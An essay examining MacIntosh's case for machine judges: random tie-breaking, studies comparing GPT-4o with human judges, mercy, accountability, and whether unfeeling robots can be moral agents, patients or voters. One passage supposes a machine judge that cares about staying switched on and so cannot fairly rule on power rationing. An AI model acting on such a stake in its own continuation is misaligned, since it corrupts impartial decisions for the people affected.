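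If the machine picks each reading half the time, two identical cases come out differently half the time, and ten identical cases all come out the same way only once in 512. A lawyer could tell a baker the odds but could not improve on them by studying the law. If the machine draws from a list of interpretations, she might improve the baker's odds by submitting nine versions of the same one. To prevent this, the machine would have to draw between the parties first.

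Neither verdict misapplies the law, but the machine has treated two identical people differently. Tasioulas notes that intuitions differ about whether this is wrong when each outcome is permissible by itself. He is willing to count it as a failure of the rule of law, because that ideal is connected with curbing arbitrary power. One of his examples is a study of American asylum cases, allocated to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Supporters of algorithms in court, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, promise to end such disparities because the same program gives the same answer to the same facts, but MacIntosh's machine lacks that advantage.

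He could add a rule that binds the machine to its own earlier verdicts. The second baker would then win because the first did, and later shopkeepers could predict how their own cases would go. But a coin toss would have made the law for the whole city, and the first baker could not have known that law in advance. The rule also works only if the machine can tell which cases are alike. Suppose the works block a florist's front door too, but she takes most of her orders by telephone. The city says her case is different from the bakers', she disagrees, and earlier cases support both sides. If the machine tosses a coin to settle that, the verdict is unpredictable again. If it has a better way of deciding, it could have used that method for the bakers. A fixed tie-breaker, like the criminal courts' practice of reading a truly doubtful statute in the accused's favour, would also be better than a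 coin toss.

The machine's reasons have some value because they prove to the second baker that the law allowed the verdict. They don't explain why he lost, since equally good reasons supported the opposite verdict, and his neighbour was given those reasons in writing. Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in producing the decision a kind of "fool's gold". The baker's lawyer could not have helped by arguing better, because her argument can only add a defensible reading to the machine's list. The machine's output looks like law on either conception, but the machine does not do what either one describes. If law is argument, a judge whom no argument can sway is not taking part in it. The rote conception requires a judge to apply an unambiguous rule literally, and the machine doesn't do that either.

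MacIntosh's case for the machine also depends on people not knowing how it works, which is hard to reconcile with the need to explain the law to the people it governs. A court could instead announce that both readings were lawful and that it had drawn lots. This would be honest and give each side an equal chance, but few people would go to such a court to find out what the law was.

### A language model in the judge's place

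MacIntosh can fairly answer that human judges also find their reasons after deciding. For *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which the judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

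Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model since overtaken by newer ones. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the 31 judges had shown the opposite pattern. Rewording the instructions did not make the model behave more like a judge, and it continued to behave like a law student. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that 91 students at elite American law schools had followed the law rather than their sympathies in the same experiment. Posner and Saran remark that most people would not think the students qualified to be judges, and conclude that whether the model judged better or worse than the judges may depend on old questions about the nature of law.

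The model's behaviour fits the rote conception, and shows that a machine can follow precedent without tossing a coin. The judges' behaviour is harder to classify. It does not really support the deliberation conception, which describes open argument about how rules apply, because the judges left whatever moved them out of their arguments. If they thought the sympathetic defendant deserved leniency, they could have written so. Their behaviour fits MacIntosh's complaint about partial officials better than either account of law.

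That is one experiment, though, and its 31 judges were spread over four versions of a case, or about eight per version. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges and, again, at best weak evidence that the law did. They also compared rules, such as "drive below 50", with looser standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and found only weak evidence that rules constrained the judges more.

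In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a follow-up on this kind of case, in which the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. This is strong evidence for automating law that has a right answer, but weaker evidence about standards, because a judge who departs from the obvious answer may be using discretion that the standard gives her.

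A language model is also a better judge than MacIntosh's random machine because its verdict depends on the legal materials put before it, so an argument can affect the verdict. The worry about reasons remains. Posner said it is not clear that the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that even a model that accurately predicted a good judge's verdict would do so from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. MacIntosh could reply that the human judges' reasons were no better. But when a case could go either way, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," while MacIntosh thought the closest cases were the safest ones to leave to a machine.

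### Mercy, explanation and changing places

Tasioulas, who does not mention MacIntosh, thinks that a good court needs equity and mercy, though he treats both as separate from the rule of law. Equity means departing from a rule to prevent an injustice that its makers did not foresee, and mercy means leniency out of compassion. The best reply about mercy is Tasioulas's own observation that legal rules can contain it, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency. MacIntosh's remorse formula is a rule of this kind. Equity is more difficult because nobody can list unforeseen cases beforehand, so MacIntosh has to rely on his more advanced robot, the one that can identify when to break the law. GPT-4o's insensitivity to sympathy does not show that such a robot is impossible, since ignoring a legally irrelevant fact is not a failure of equity.

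Pasquale objects that due process depends on people explaining things to other people, in language, and taking responsibility for those explanations. He contrasts a lawyer, who must answer for bad advice, with DoNotPay, whose terms made users cover the company's losses if their use of the service led to a claim against it. The demand for ordinary language has become much easier to meet since he wrote in 2019. Posner says AI systems now produce polished opinions that are hard to tell from human ones. To meet the demand for responsibility, MacIntosh could have an official sign each opinion and answer for it. But the signature would mean little unless the official had read the opinion and was free to reject it, and then a person would be judging with a machine's help. Tasioulas adds that the people who design a system have only a diffuse responsibility to everyone it affects, whereas a judge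 is responsible for a particular decision about one person.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, which Pasquale reviewed for Jotwell in 2019, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that anyone who judges others in a democracy should also be exposed to the processes and effects of judgment. The judge should be able to tell the defendant that we have all imposed these limits on ourselves, and that the defendant merely happens to be the one who must answer to them today. The defendant should be able to think that we carry out this process ourselves, and that someone else merely happens to be doing it this time. They think this reversibility matters even if it makes verdicts no more accurate. Part of their concern is that a machine cannot experience punishment, but their argument about self-government does not depend on that.

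MacIntosh's best reply is that citizens who adopt a machine judge remain subject to it. A legislator who votes for automatic speeding fines can be fined too, so the limits are still ones that people have imposed on themselves. Human judges don't always meet the standard either, since a citizen who rules on asylum claims will never have to seek asylum in her own country. But citizens would still lose their part in carrying out the process. How much this loss matters probably varies with the case. Few drivers would miss a human judge over a parking fine, but a defendant facing prison might miss one badly. Still, if she were innocent and the machine were more accurate, she would have good reason to choose the machine.

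## A robot that reasons but cannot feel

In the last part of the article, MacIntosh asks what machines could not do in law and morality. He answers "Perhaps nothing", if people can design them well enough, and then considers what a machine would need to take a full part in both. He thinks following rules is not enough, because anyone who understands the law knows that people should sometimes break it.

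A moral agent is a being that others can hold to moral rules and that must answer for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests others must take into account. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's wording, that a moral patient matters "in its own right, for its own sake". Most adults are both. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, because people owe her care but cannot yet blame her for what she does. MacIntosh has to decide whether a machine could be an agent without being a patient.

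### Writing the rules together

He takes his answer from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who based morality on reason. In outline, MacIntosh argues as follows.

1. People have ends, which are goals whose attainment matters to them for its own sake.
2. What matters to one person should matter somewhat to others, because it matters to her. So nobody may use her merely as a means to their own goals.
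3. People therefore need rules about when they must help one another and when they need only keep out of the way.
4. A person may follow a rule only if she could will, without contradiction, that everyone in similar circumstances follow it.
5. People may adopt whatever ends they could pursue while everyone kept to such rules.
6. All who have ends apply the same test, so they write the rules together. Kant calls this community the kingdom of ends.

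Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone short of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and his own would not get him the loan. He also uses the lender merely as a means, since she would refuse if she knew his plan.

MacIntosh instead treats a rule as contradictory if, in some situation, a person could obey one part of it only by violating another. A machine could check for that fairly easily, but the check is much weaker than Kant's. The borrower's rule has no such conflict and defeats itself only when everyone follows it. To see this, a machine would have to work out how lenders would react, which takes knowledge of people as well as logic.

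### Conditions for answering for itself

MacIntosh would let a machine choose its own conduct once it could do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where people expect it to work. He would hold the machine accountable, rather than its makers or users, once it could genuinely select its own ends. He thinks this is achievable. Parents teach children some ends and leave others to genes and experience. Similarly, a programmer could give a robot some ends and a procedure for forming others from experience. The robot's ends would not all be predictable, since nobody can foresee everything that will happen to it.

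A machine that met both standards would be a full moral agent, which in his view takes four things.

1. It makes choices because they are arguably the right ones.
2. It can justify its choices and respond to arguments against them.
3. It can learn morally from other agents and from its own experience.
4. It is itself a moral patient, which he explains here as having a disposition to have ends.

These conditions partly address Sharkey's objection that robots cannot answer for their actions. But they cover only giving reasons for an action, and people usually also expect a wrongdoer to make amends or accept a penalty.

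### Fit to rule but not to vote

Suppose a machine adopts the goal of sorting the pebbles on an empty beach by colour. It can explain what is good about the arrangement, and it stops whenever swimmers want the beach. If a walker kicks the rows apart, the machine starts again without frustration, because it cannot feel anything.

MacIntosh thinks that in such a case people may have no duty to leave the rows of pebbles alone, since nobody, including the robot, cares whether it succeeds. He regards an unfeeling robot as property, whose existence changes nobody's duties, whereas a baby's birth changes them at once. The robot's judgement that the rows are worth having is "merely information". Its reasons might persuade people that they are right to want sorted pebbles, but the judgement itself gives them no further reason to leave the rows alone.

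MacIntosh concludes that an unfeeling robot might be fit to rule people but not to vote with them, which he admits is strange. People could tell it their goals, and it might work out better than they could which rules would give everyone the best chance of achieving them. But he thinks the purpose of voting is to add up everyone's felt preferences, and the robot has none.

MacIntosh is right that good judgement does not earn anyone a vote. An economist may know far more about taxation than her neighbour, but each has one vote. But people don't vote only to register what they want for themselves. A childless voter may support a school tax because she thinks it is fair. Citizens also claim a vote because they have to live under the laws.

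The ruler in MacIntosh's example is really an adviser. Suppose 60 villagers want the common for a football pitch and 40 want it for allotments. No rule gives all of them their best chance, so someone has to decide how to weigh their ends, and villagers would normally do that by voting. Responsibility is also a problem, because if only a feeling being can be a moral patient, the unfeeling ruler fails the fourth condition and is not a full moral agent. By MacIntosh's own standard, its makers or installers would then have to answer for its decisions, and they could reasonably want the power to overrule it.

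### Whether an agent must care

MacIntosh changed his mind between the 2014 draft and the article about whether a moral agent must be able to feel, and he does not quite settle on a view in the article. In the draft, he required a moral agent to know from experience what suffering is like, so that it could reject an act because of how being subjected to it would feel. In the article, he calls such knowledge ideal but suggests that a certain disposition might do instead. The more likely it was that pursuing an end would hinder others in pursuing theirs, the less likely the machine would be to adopt that end. Engineers could build this in without first discovering how to make a machine feel. Yet he ends the article with the sentence "A fully moral and legal agent must care."

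As MacIntosh describes it, the machine's disposition responds to how likely a plan is to interfere with people's ends, not to how much those ends matter. A plan almost certain to spoil a picnic would deter the machine more than a plan with a one-in-ten chance of cutting off a hospital's power. A person moved by others' suffering would not make that mistake. But the machine would not need feelings to avoid the mistake, since people could tell it how much each end matters to them and its designers could weight the ends accordingly.

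In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) defends a view close to the article's suggestion. Semler argues that a robot with no experiences could act intentionally, grasp moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. In Semler's view, a robot acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to be morally competent. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to harm an octopus even though they cannot imagine how an octopus suffers.

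The octopus example shows that an agent need not have had the same experience as the victim, but the people who worry about octopuses have all been in pain themselves, so it doesn't settle whether an agent could do without experience altogether. Semler accepts that the claim is partly speculative, because no such agent exists, but thinks opponents must now explain what feeling adds.

In a footnote, MacIntosh explains why some jobs may require feelings. A nurse caring for the dying ought to feel compassion, and a judge passing sentence may need certain feelings in order to express the community's disapproval. This raises a difficulty for his own machine judge, which sentences by remorse score and feels nothing. He adds that where a killing is necessary, it may be better if the killer feels no guilt. So the footnote supports requiring feeling in some roles, but not in every moral agent.

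The article's last sentence makes more sense as a claim about membership. MacIntosh says there that a being with no emotional stake in its ends would not be entitled to help design the rules. On this reading, an unfeeling machine could behave as well as anyone and still have no right to a say. This removes the contradiction, but it makes a "full" agent just an agent that is also a patient. It is still unclear whether a patient has to feel. MacIntosh's fourth condition explains being a patient as having a disposition to have ends, which the pebble sorter has, but soon afterwards he says that robots without feelings cannot be patients.

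### New claimants

If full legal competence does require feeling, fully competent machines will have interests of their own. MacIntosh notes that people could manufacture them in large numbers, and that the machines might overwhelm human voters if they could vote. They would also have rights to resources, which society would have to balance against their contributions. It would be wrong to create feeling machines that could not arrange good feelings for themselves, since the makers would know that the machines' lives would be torture. He concedes that all this might cancel his original reason for building them.

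In a town of 10,000 voters, 10,001 robots would be a majority. They would also be hard to count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are easy to count, whereas an AI system might copy itself and later merge with its copies. If a robot made nine copies of itself the night before an election, it would seem fair for the ten to share one vote. After ten years in different jobs, the copies might have quite different goals, and a single vote would no longer seem fair.

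Feeling also threatens the impartiality that made machines attractive. A machine judge that cared about staying switched on could not fairly hear a dispute over power rationing. In another footnote, MacIntosh borrows the philosopher Susan Wolf's idea that a good life sometimes puts other things ahead of moral duty. He is tempted to conclude that a complete legal machine would also have to be a little idiosyncratic, although he wanted machines partly to replace idiosyncratic officials.

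He takes his reply from David Gauthier, whose account of rational co-operation he had discussed in 1989. If the robots chose only ends that passed Kant's test, he says, co-operation between them and people would be guaranteed to produce a surplus that could be shared to both sides' advantage. Suppose people alone can produce 100 units of goods, robots alone 60, and the two together 200. Co-operation then adds 40 units. If they split these equally, people get 120 units and robots get 80, so people are better off than if they had never built the robots.

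MacIntosh makes an exception for absolute scarcity, where one side can gain only if the other loses. If hospitals need 80 units of electricity, robots need 60, and nobody can generate more than 100, no bargain will satisfy both.

Even without scarcity, "guaranteed" is too strong. Kant's test stops people from adopting ends that would wreck other people's, but it does not make anyone useful to anyone else. The political philosopher John Rawls held that people have reason to accept fair terms when they are roughly equal in power and resources are moderately scarce, so that they need one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls and object that machines that could copy themselves and ran on electricity might not need people at all. If the robots could produce all 200 units alone, sharing would gain them nothing. Robots that followed Kant's test would still respect people's ends, but out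 of duty, so the appeal to Gauthier would add nothing.

A simpler solution is to avoid building complete legal agents. In the 2014 draft, MacIntosh allowed that robots without interests could compile human norms, check laws for consistency, and administer and enforce them. Beings with interests would run the system and choose its goals. This would save much of the original argument, provided the robots could pass hard cases to people and unfeeling machines really have no claims.

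### Reason without feeling

Kant gives little support to the idea that an unfeeling machine has no claims. In a passage that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, he calls rational autonomy "the ground of the dignity of a human and of every rational nature". According to a passage in MacIntosh's notes, a rational being is a member of the kingdom of ends if it both gives the laws and is subject to them, with no mention of feeling. MacIntosh adds feeling by saying that ends must matter to those who have them and treating mattering as an emotion. A Kantian could still exclude robots by denying that a programmed thing is free, but MacIntosh cannot easily say this because he thinks a robot could select its ends by a procedure that people wrote.

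Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes Artemis, who is much like the unfeeling robot and might be a robot or an alien. She acts on sound reflection about her reasons, and nobody has manipulated her values, but she has no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. Mogensen agrees with MacIntosh that nothing can be good or bad for her, because she has no feelings about anything. But people owe one another respect as well as concern for their welfare. For example, it would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew even if she needed the protein, because she has decided not to eat meat. Artemis makes decisions too, so on this view people could wrong her by overriding them, even though they could not harm her.

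Mogensen supports this with a thought experiment from David Chalmers about "Vulcans", who are conscious but have no emotions, pleasures or pains. If they had no moral standing, it would be permissible to kill any number of them to give a hamster a huckleberry, which seems monstrous. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a being without consciousness would have moral standing. Mogensen is less sure about beings with no experience at all, and takes seriously the possibility that autonomy requires consciousness. For instance, seeing snow in the garden may justify the belief that it has snowed partly because of what the experience is like. MacIntosh never says whether his unfeeling machine is conscious, although its moral standing may depend on that.

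Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that even a machine with no experiences could be a person in Rawls's sense if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. On their reading, it would have a sense of justice if it kept to fair terms even when it could gain by breaking them. Its conception of the good could leave out feelings, like that of an artist who cares about her work and not about her own happiness. They do not think current AI systems have these capacities. They argue that a machine that did would have a citizen's standing, though its rights might differ from a human's.

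They also object to testing for feeling, and their objection is a problem for MacIntosh's account of voting. If votes add up felt preferences, a woman who feels pleasure and disappointment only faintly has less to contribute than her neighbours, but nobody thinks she should have less of a vote. MacIntosh could set a threshold that everyone meets, but he would then have to explain why a little feeling makes so much difference. Still, Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that people could share despite deep disagreements, so the argument shows at most that a liberal state should not require citizens to feel. It does not show that a machine with no inner life can be wronged. The comparison with the artist is also imperfect, because she presumably minds when her work goes badly.

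It is far from settled whether an AI system must be conscious to be a moral patient. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists agency, desires and the potential to perfect one's own capacities among the live proposals for what could be enough without consciousness.

If Mogensen is right, an unfeeling agent has some claims but not others. Someone who asks for money for food has a claim on other people that she would not have if she wanted the money for her church, even if she cared more about the church. Similarly, if the pebble sorter were autonomous, the walker should have left its rows alone, but nobody would have to help it sort. It might also have a claim to some say in laws that restricted what it could do. If so, MacIntosh could not avoid the problem of robot numbers merely by proposing robots without feelings. He could avoid it by proposing machines that never chose their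 own ends, but they would also be less able to tell when someone ought to break the law.
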